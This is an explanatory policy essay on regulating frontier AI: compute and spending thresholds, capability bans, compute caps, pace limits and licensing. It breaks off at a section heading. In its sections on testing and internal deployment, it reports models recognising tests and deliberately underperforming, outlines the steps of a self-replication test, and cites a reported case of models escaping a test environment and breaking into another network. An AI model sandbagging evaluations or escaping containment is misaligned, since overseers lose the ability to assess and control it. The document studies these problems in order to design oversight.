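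Lawmakers use compute thresholds both to identify dangerous models and to exempt developers who cannot afford to comply. A fixed threshold can become too high for the first purpose and too low for the second. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper chips let small companies buy more compute, which is a reason to raise it.

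Suppose that training a model with dangerous abilities now takes 10²⁶ operations and that a small company can afford 10²⁴. A threshold anywhere between the two would cover every dangerous model and exempt every small company. If better algorithms cut the operations needed to a third every year, and cheaper chips raise what a small company can afford by half, the two figures meet after about three years. From then on, no single threshold can do both, however often officials revise it.

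This is a case of rule misspecification, in which a law relies on a measurable proxy that drifts away from the law's purpose. Companies can then comply fully while the danger grows. Some may exploit this deliberately, and Cohere warned that developers might game compute thresholds. But it can also happen without any intent to evade the law, since training models efficiently saves companies money and they would do it even if SB 53 did not exist.

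### Testing the model, the risk or the company

A capability threshold attaches duties to a level of dangerous ability, which is much closer to what lawmakers care about. But tests of ability happen late in development, and unless every developer must run them, the law in practice also needs a first check that is easier to apply to decide who must.

A risk threshold sets the amount of harm that society will accept. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung described one under which an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They considered a risk threshold more principled than a capability threshold, because it directly defines what is unacceptable, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommended that companies use risk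 thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions. A risk threshold is even less practical for deciding who is covered, because a developer would need a credible estimate of the risk before it knew whether the law required it to make one.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying the threshold to the company instead of the model, for example by covering developers that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development. Many of a regulator's concerns are about the company anyway, including its security, how it uses models internally before release, and whether its managers act on bad test results. A spending threshold would also remain useful as better algorithms undermine compute thresholds, because a laboratory that trains each model more cheaply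 is likely to spend the savings on more research.

A California bill introduced in December 2026 uses a test of this kind. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the co-sponsors on the bill, describe it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the previous twelve months and have trained at least one model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The table compares this combination with simpler tests for four invented developers.

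| Developer | Model above 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | Research spending above $1 billion | That spending and a model above 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory with an efficient frontier model (5 × 10²⁵) | Missed | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Heavily funded start-up with the same model and no sales | Missed | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Supermarket chain with a small customer-service model | Not covered | Covered needlessly | Not covered | Not covered |
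| Small company that copied a stronger model (3 × 10²⁴) | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A revenue test used alone covers the established laboratory that falls below California's threshold, and a spending test also covers the start-up. When either test is combined with a compute threshold, it exempts small developers, so the compute threshold can be set low enough to allow for better algorithms that let developers build capable models with less compute. The drawback is new disputes about accounting, such as what counts as frontier research and whether a company has moved some of it to an affiliate.

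None of these tests covers the small company that copied a stronger model. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

### What experts agreed on

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford University surveyed specialists about these choices (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 (43.8%) took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. They rated 98 statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Every question was optional and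 many people dropped out, so about 160 rated the first statements and about 113 the last. The team also ran a public consultation.

Participants generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose and measure, and did not want companies or governments to set them alone. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and authorities could enforce. They were divided on training compute. Some valued it as easy to measure and check, while others thought that developers could game it or that it would soon stop working. But they widely agreed that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk. Hooker and Heim had both argued something similar, and this position still allows compute as a first filter.

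The survey is weaker evidence on whether thresholds are a good idea. Schuett and colleagues did not ask that directly, and they acknowledge that a questionnaire full of statements about thresholds may have suggested that thresholds were desirable, though some participants still questioned them. The answers also predate Kaplan's disclosure by two years, and participants who expected compute thresholds to go out of date now have better evidence for that view.

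### Who may move the line

If a threshold is going to become outdated, it matters who can change it and how fast. The European Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation. An early version of California's SB 53 similarly let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, and also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. The state's Department of Technology now reviews the definitions every year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which must pass a new law to adopt them.

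The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the California Department of Technology to aim for definitions that let developers know early whether they are covered, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. These aims are sensible, but they favour compute, revenue and spending over tests of a model's abilities, which come late and are complicated to run. If the department followed them closely, it could keep choosing convenient proxies. It would do better to check each year whether the models it considers most dangerous are above the threshold, and to recommend a change when they are not.

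California is also considering rules with no threshold. In November 2026, a state review recommended mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Such standards could cover the small company in the last row of the table. They would also apply to thousands of harmless developers, so they would have to be cheap to meet and simple to check.

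## Limits on what AI systems may be able to do

A capability limit restricts what developers may build, whereas a threshold only decides which developers have duties. Suppose a government worries about models that can break into well-defended computer networks. It could ban models with that ability, or permit them only if the developer adds safeguards. It could cap the computation used to build any model at a level too low to produce the ability. Or it could slow the growth of AI abilities in general, to give defenders more time to prepare. Inspectors would check these rules in different ways, and the rules that target the dangerous ability most directly are the hardest to check.

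### Banning a named ability

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists candidates for a ban in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. They include systems that replicate themselves and evolve, systems designed to escape confinement, and systems that can improve themselves without human help. *A Narrow Path*, another policy plan, contains similar bans. Such bans apply directly to dangerous capabilities, so they do not go out of date when chips or algorithms improve.

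Testers could check compliance with a ban on models that can copy themselves without permission by putting a model inside a sealed imitation of a company's network and telling it to set up a copy elsewhere. They would watch whether it found its own weights, obtained a password, took over a second machine and started a working copy there. But these steps are mostly ordinary system administration, and companies pay for models that are good at it. Banning the general skill would cover many useful coding agents, while banning only the act would leave the ability in place and apply only after something had gone wrong. A workable rule would probably forbid releasing a model that completes the whole sequence more often than a stated rate on a network secured to a stated standard, though people would then argue about where to set both.

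Banning only systems *designed* to do something dangerous is easier to enforce, because an inspector can look for evidence of intent in a company's documents, but it misses dangerous abilities that nobody intended. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points to this gap in the international protocol on blinding lasers, which covers weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and is not meant to stop anyone from making one by accident.

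A draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute bans artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability. In practice, the ban therefore relies on the draft's computing limits, and governments are to presume that anyone who breaks those limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

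### Requiring safeguards once an ability appears

A conditional limit lets a developer build a dangerous ability if the developer can contain it. Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are a current example. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons.

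In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that its more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, the same verdict it had reached on Mythos 5.1 with "some uncertainty". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

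An inspector has to check both whether the ability has appeared and whether the safeguards hold. The safeguards are easier to check, because hired attackers can try to get past them and count how often they succeed. Both checks currently depend heavily on the company's own tests, and the company can also rewrite the thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the threshold for novel weapons and to one for automated AI research. A company may have good reasons to revise an early definition, but if a law simply adopted the company's thresholds, the company could change its own legal duties.

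A conditional limit must also specify what happens if the ability arrives before the safeguards are ready. If the developer may continue anyway, the limit is only a target for its safety team. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It can still choose to stop, and in November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. But rivals and regulators cannot rely on a voluntary choice as they could on a binding rule. A company that stops alone may also lose its lead to a less careful one. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom that makes the risks worse. This is a reason to require the stop by law, so that it applies to every developer.

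### Why tests can miss an ability

A single successful test shows that a model can do something. A failed test might mean that the model lacks the ability, but it might also mean that the testers wrote poor instructions, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too early, in which case somebody else may later succeed with the same model.

Even perfect testers face a statistical limit. Suppose they try 300 times to get a model to complete a dangerous task, and it fails every time. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be:

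0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The testers can be only about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%. If the rate were just under 1% and 10,000 people later made the same attempt, nearly a hundred would be expected to succeed. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about three million failures and no successes.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. This is becoming harder to assume because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously or deliberately do worse, and repeating the test will not correct the error. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August assessment that its models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than it believes.

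Testers can reduce the risk of missing a dangerous ability in several ways. They can test the model on an easier step that the dangerous task requires, because failing that step is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than failing the whole task. They can give the model extra training meant to bring out abilities it is not showing. They can also set the warning threshold well below the level of ability that concerns them. Testing easier steps worked best when models were weak. Once a model passes all of them, testers have to judge how close it is to completing the hard one. Several companies were in roughly this position in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models could meaningfully help novices with biological weapons.

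Outside examiners help reduce bias but may not be able to show their evidence. METR, an independent evaluation group, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published its main conclusions about risk. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even people who had seen all of that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

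A law therefore has to specify who has the burden of proof when a test is inconclusive. The model is allowed if the regulator must prove that it has a dangerous ability, but blocked if the developer must show that it doesn't.

### Capping computation

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system could do, but nobody can confidently predict that beforehand, so they limit compute instead. A compute ceiling is stricter than the compute thresholds in European and Californian law. Crossing those thresholds only triggers duties, but a developer may not exceed the ceiling even after extensive testing and paperwork.

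Their proposal and Aguirre's differ by a factor of a thousand in where they put the ceiling.

| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of an existing model) |
| Cap on running a model | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | None |
| Lower level of oversight | Reports above 10²⁵ FLOP | Approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP |
| Check on hardware | Remote permission for linked clusters that can perform 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | Inspection of clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips |

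Aguirre's cap on running a model equals the output of about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A cluster working at that rate would reach his training cap in 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. The cap on running a model also covers the extra reasoning it does in use, which a training limit does not cover.

Aguirre also counts compute more broadly than existing laws do. Under the method in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, if a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, the compute used to train the stronger model is added to its total. The small company in the earlier example, which used only 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations to copy a much larger system, would have a total above 10²⁶. This closes a loophole, but it would be laborious to apply because a developer that gathers text from the web may not know which models wrote it. The counting also stops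 wherever a person has made a "significant change" to the material, and companies would dispute what that phrase means.

To enforce the caps, Aguirre wants chips with built-in security features, like those that make a stolen phone useless. A large cluster of these chips would stop running unless a remote authority regularly renewed its permission. He thinks governments could run such a system through a handful of hardware companies, without access to anyone's models or data.

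Aguirre's training cap was still generous in 2026. Kaplan disclosed that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than a tenth of the cap, at least by the usual way of counting. Aguirre accepts that a compute cap is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the cap is quite low. He intends his mainly to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and relies on liability and licensing for systems below it.

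Scher and colleagues want a much lower ceiling, below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that ceiling by the middle of that year. People could keep using those models, many of which have published weights that nobody can withdraw. A separate limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

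The draft enforces its ceiling by controlling the number of chips in one place. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take a week to reach the monitoring level of 10²² operations and about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. A developer using unmonitored chips could therefore break the ban only very slowly, or by secretly linking several small clusters.

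### Lowering the ceiling as algorithms improve

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year, so a compute ceiling must fall at the same rate to keep the permitted level of ability constant. In a little over four years, Aguirre's training cap would have to drop from 10²⁷ to 10²⁵, and the threshold for the draft treaty's ban from 10²⁴ to 10²².

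The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to shrink. A limit of sixteen H100s would fall to five after one year and to fewer than two after the second, and by the third year a single chip would exceed it. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 at once, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

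Aguirre would let a new international agency lower the cap on compute to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer something close to provable guarantees of safety. He concedes that compute might eventually become largely irrelevant. Governments would then need limits based on risk or ability.

Under the draft treaty, the head of a technical body could lower the ceiling immediately if delay posed a security risk. The higher ceiling would return after thirty days unless the United States and China, the first members of the executive council, both approved the change. Testing models trained in the monitored range would help the technical body learn when to act.

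Scher and colleagues do not expect this to be enough by itself, so they would also ban research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and restrict monitored training runs to approved techniques. The arithmetic supports the narrow point that a fixed compute limit cannot last while algorithms improve freely. But banning research is far more intrusive than counting chips, and inspectors might find little evidence of a successful secret project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

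In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a ceiling on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The ceiling would automatically account for better algorithms, because they lower the loss and so a more efficient developer would reach the limit with less compute. It is also conditional, since Pachocki's statement, quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, asks developers not to cross a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone.

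Loss per token is hard to compare between companies because their software can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose that two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,250 tokens, its model's loss per token is 0.72. If another company's splits it into 1,500, its model's loss per token is 0.60. A limit that bars losses below 0.70 would stop the second model and allow the first. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic and OpenAI do split text differently. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could fix the problem fairly easily with a shared set of test texts.

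They worry more about cheating. A very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinitely bad score, and subtler tricks of the same kind might get past an auditor. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of o3's lead over GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with roughly the same loss. A limit on loss alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that has its own safety problems.

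### Limiting the pace

A limit on pace lets capabilities grow, but more slowly. In 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for setting such a limit. The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, found the idea popular and distinguished it from a complete pause, but complained that "no one knows what that means" in practice.

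On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

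The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, estimated a far smaller effect. Its model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Research continued during the six weeks, so the training run, once it begins, can use what researchers discovered in the meantime and make up much of the lost time.

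The group has published estimates for other measures too.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model to improve later ones | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| The same wait set at 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |
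| Cap of 15% on the share of compute used for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year until an "intelligence explosion" |

The models behind these figures are very uncertain and the milestones differ, so the table gives at most a rough ranking. Still, it suggests that limiting research has much more effect than postponing a training run.

The estimate for Anthropic's delay is a poor guide to the effect of a binding rule on all developers. It concerns one run at one company, whose rivals were free to use the same six weeks to catch up or move ahead. A binding rule would remove that advantage, and it could also last longer and restrict research. But a law that only postponed the start of pretraining at every company would let all their researchers keep working, so it might achieve much less than the length of the postponement suggests. A count of days also doesn't measure what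 Anthropic wanted the time for. If the company used it to make its weights harder to steal, six weeks could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule.

Inspectors would need access to a company's internal information to check most pace limits. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job on its chips, classify the jobs and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. In their illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and uses more of it for serving customers and for safety. Inspectors would need similar records to check a waiting period, because otherwise a company could use its newest model for research on unmonitored chips.

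In the fuller version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) acknowledge that the basic audit would not be robust enough if companies were under pressure to cheat. They think stronger measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported the permitted 15% might actually be using 21%. Deciding what counts as capabilities research would be even harder, since the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

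Slowing down also lets unused progress accumulate, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If companies are barred from training a stronger model but keep finding better algorithms, somebody could steal those algorithms, or the companies could leap ahead when the limit ends. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit is worthwhile unless the harm from the later surge outweighs the time gained, and they would also restrict research on algorithms to reduce the surge.

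### When dangerous and useful abilities overlap

The main objection to capability limits is that the same ability often does both harm and good. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help a thief exploit it or help the bank repair it. Knowledge of how viruses spread is useful for making vaccines as well as weapons.

Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how capability limits can affect legitimate users. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards conservatively, so that a weaker model answered questions on some topics. The company acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Two months later it cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce these mistakes, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude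 Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Virology and toxicology stayed blocked, which still affected people studying how to treat infections and poisonings.

One reply is to restrict who may use an ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This answers much of the objection for models that a company runs on its own computers, but it doesn't help with models whose weights are published. Even a closed model still contains the ability, and anyone who stole the weights would get it without the safeguards.

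Aguirre responds by proposing limits on combinations of properties. He is most worried about systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, and would put the strictest rules on those. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins at an expert level, is highly capable and a self-driving car is autonomous, but both are narrow, so neither has all three properties. Scher and colleagues would similarly allow exceptions for self-driving vehicles and medical technology. This approach would protect many of the benefits people hope AI will bring to science, but not those that depend on a general assistant able to work alone for days, which the leading companies are also trying to sell.

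A pace limit delays useful abilities rather than forbidding them, but some people need them sooner. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, yet he still argues for slowing down. This objection is weakest against a short delay or a limit on access, and strongest against the draft treaty, under which the halt to more capable general systems could last for decades.

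## Licences that must be obtained first

Under licensing, officials judge each case, whereas a capability limit applies one rule to every developer, however useful a particular model might be. Anyone who wants to run an airline, a power station or a bank, or to sell a new medicine, already needs government permission first.

Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued early and in detail for licensing frontier models. Ordinary enforcement punishes a company after it has broken a rule, and they wanted a way to intervene before harm occurred. They proposed a licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop it. They also worried that licensing the models of 2023 would burden developers disproportionately to the risk. They thought licensing made sense only where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked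 inadequate. By late 2026 no American law required such a licence, though Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

### From application to approval

In *AI Regulation*, the Cambridge researcher Shahar Avin drew a licensing procedure as a flowchart that runs from the first plan for a model to the end of its commercial use.

The seller of computing power makes the first check. Like a bank, it must know who its customers are, and it must refuse any developer on a sanctions list. The next step depends on the capabilities the developer expects the model to have. If the expected risk is low, only ordinary law applies from then on. If it is very high, training the model is a serious crime. For anything in between, the developer needs permission to train high-risk models, either through a licence from a national regulator or through a recognised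 peer-review process.

A developer with permission then assesses the risks of the particular model, an auditor reviews the assessment, and the regulator receives a report. The developer trains the smallest version worth testing and hands it to outside evaluators. If that version behaves in unexpectedly risky ways, the developer must stop, tell the regulator and publish a warning to other researchers. Otherwise, it trains larger versions in steps, submitting a saved copy for evaluation at each step. It goes through a similar process when it trains the model for particular uses.

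Before release, experts try to make the model behave harmfully, and members of the public see demonstrations and comment on its benefits and risks. If the benefits outweigh the risks, the developer releases the model gradually through a channel it can monitor. Outside auditors regularly check whether changes in the world have made the model more dangerous. After some years of exclusive use, a safe model becomes open source and a dangerous one passes to a national or international body. This last step is the most doubtful, since nobody can recall published weights if the auditors turn out to be wrong.

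The seller's check costs little and could also expose developers who never apply. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask in *An FDA for AI?* whether the methods of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would suit frontier AI. They point out that large training runs need so much hardware that a seller might notice an unreported one. But the seller sees only who the customer is and how much computing it buys, and can infer little from that about what the model can do. A company that trains on its own chips, as Google does, has no seller to check it.

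Most of this procedure did not yet exist when Avin drew it. He marked the law creating a regulator, the licences and the state's capacity to detect unlicensed training as "not started". He also listed dangers that the procedure does not address, including a model that becomes deceptive between one training step and the next without warning.

### What the developer has to prove

Carpenter and Ezell describe medicines regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's veto. A company tests a drug first on animals and then on people in several phases, and the regulator follows the trials roughly as they happen. The company then files a huge dossier, which the regulator uses to make its decision. The testing and the veto strengthen each other. The company follows the regulator's methods because it cannot sell the drug otherwise, and it runs more tests than it would choose to because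 the regulator sets a higher bar.

The main document in an AI licence application could be a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British law has required them from operators of offshore oil platforms since shortly after the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people. An AI developer might claim that its model, when run only on the company's own servers, will not meaningfully help a novice to make a known biological weapon. It could support that claim by arguing that the model performs poorly on the hardest steps, that filters block most requests for help with the rest, and that staff close the accounts of people who keep trying. Each point needs its own evidence, such as test scores, the results of attacks by hired testers, and records of how quickly staff responded.

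Setting out the argument like this helps a reviewer find layers that depend on one another. If the staff learn of an attack only when the filter flags it, a request that gets past the filter also goes unnoticed by the staff, so the two count as one safeguard.

Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the developer when tests are inconclusive. Suppose that ten of every hundred models are dangerous. Tests correctly classify eighty of the hundred, including four of the dangerous ones, and are inconclusive for the other twenty, six of which are dangerous. If the regulator must prove danger, all twenty are released, including the six dangerous ones. Requiring the developer to prove safety holds back all twenty, so fourteen harmless models have to wait for better evidence. Whether this delay is justified depends on how bad a dangerous release would be, and it probably is justified for a model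 that could help to start a pandemic.

Officials can also correct for a crude compute threshold by quickly clearing the harmless models above it, so lawmakers can set it low enough to cover efficient frontier models. Officials could review a dangerous model below the threshold only if the law let the regulator bring it under the rules, as the European Commission already can.

### Licensing a developer and approving a model

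A developer licence resembles a banking licence. Officials examine the company's security, staff and record, then allow it to work on many models. Model approval is closer to the approval of a medicine, because officials examine what one product can do. Avin uses both. The developer needs permission to train high-risk models, and each model must then pass its own tests.

A developer licence is not enough by itself, because a careful company can still train a dangerous model by accident. Model approval is difficult because it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, point out that developers update their systems often and that an update can change a model's behaviour substantially. The regulator therefore has to define which updates require a new application. Carpenter and Ezell add that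 other businesses change the risk when they train a model further or connect it to new tools, and often know too little about the model to test it well.

The FDA has already faced a milder version of this problem. It had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, and it has begun to approve some future changes along with the device. The manufacturer may then make limited updates, but may not extend the device to a different group of patients. Guha and colleagues caution that this approach may not suit frontier models, which have far more uses than a medical device. Still, a regulator could let a licensed developer repair filters and fix bugs without asking, and require a new application when the developer does another large training run, finds that the model has passed a stated level of ability, or wants to publish the weights.

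Who needs a developer licence also matters. A 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required one only from platforms with very large sales and numbers of users. Guha and colleagues note that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a test based on existing customers can miss a company that is about to become very important. The research-spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed would avoid that gap.

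### Gates before training, internal use and release

A regulator can require permission at several points in a model's life. Requiring it earlier gives the regulator more chance to prevent harm but less evidence on which to base a decision.

| Gate | Main evidence | Harm it can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Security, plans, forecasts of ability | Theft during training; runs that nobody should start | Abilities that nobody predicted |
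| Before internal use | Tests of the trained model | Harm from the company's own use | Accidents during training and testing |
| Before release | Fuller tests of the model and its safeguards | Misuse by customers; publication of dangerous weights | Everything that happens inside the company first |

The history of thalidomide, a sedative, shows the value of requiring approval before release and the main gap in that requirement. In 1960, a company applied to sell the drug in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official in charge of the application, kept asking for better evidence of safety and had still not approved the drug when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. Thousands of children were born with these defects in countries that had allowed its sale. But the company had already sent samples to more than a thousand American doctors as an experimental drug, and some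 American children suffered the same injuries. Congress tightened the law in 1962, and companies have since had to go through the FDA before they test a new drug on people.

Frontier models have a similar gap between training and release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines internal deployment, the use of a system only by the company that developed it. Companies have access to their most advanced models first, and their staff may use them with fewer safeguards than customers would get. The most valuable internal use is AI research. A company whose models speed up its research can pull further ahead of its rivals, so it has a reason to keep its best model private, possibly for the model's whole working life, in which case a licence required only for release would never apply.

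Stix and colleagues worry most about two outcomes. A model that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend could do AI research for the company and gain access to more and more of its resources. Or a company could gain enormous power through its private models before anyone outside noticed. Both outcomes are still hypothetical, but a company's internal work has already caused harm. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), five senators describe how OpenAI models escaped from their testing environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's network without being told to. This happened during an internal evaluation, so a licence covering only what customers may use would not have applied.

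A licence requirement for internal use might not have applied either, if its rules treated testing as a step before use. The regulator would need to attach conditions to the earlier training licence, such as a standard for isolating test systems, so that they already applied when the first evaluation began.

New legislation may not always be necessary to cover internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than twenty passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could include more than public or commercial release. They recommend tests for secret misbehaviour before internal use, limits on which staff may use a model, two internal bodies to supervise it, reports to selected government agencies, and joint emergency plans. They call this a Swiss cheese approach, but address the recommendations to the companies,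 whose managers would run most of the layers. If a regulator made these measures licence conditions and checked compliance, it would add a layer that those managers do not control.

### Conditions, checks and withdrawal

Approval normally comes with conditions. For a development licence, Anderljung and colleagues suggest protection against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before every new training run. To check compliance, the regulator would need powers to demand information, visit sites and require audits.

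Medicines regulation shows how easily conditions can go unmet once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers made 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of them, or 31%, and submitted another 8 for review. A company has little reason to hurry when it can go on selling in the meantime. An AI regulator could issue licences that expire unless the developer provides the promised evidence, so that the developer would lose out from any delay.

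Withdrawing a licence is a stronger threat than a fine, but it is a drastic step when customers depend on a model. A milder threat may work better from day to day. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies earn more from their newest products than from older ones, so even a profitable company wants a good reputation with the officials who will judge its next application. AI companies also compete on their newest models, so a regulator could often get its way by asking for more evidence before approving the next one.

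In June 2026 the US government forced two models off the market without a licensing law. At the start of the month President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

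The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed the cause was a narrow method of getting past Fable's safeguards, which officials had helped to test in the weeks before launch. Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls completely on June 30.

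The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that such actions amount to licensing without a statute. The five senators asked the administration what notice companies would get, how they could submit technical evidence, how long decisions would take and how companies could appeal. The libertarian Cato Institute opposes requiring approval before release, yet it found the informal process in some ways worse than formal licensing, which at least has to give reasons and allow appeals. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if a transparent and fair law governs it. That critics and supporters of licensing agree on this is good evidence that a power to withdraw permission needs a published procedure, even if the regulator can also issue emergency orders for dangers that cannot wait.

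### Broad principles and detailed rules

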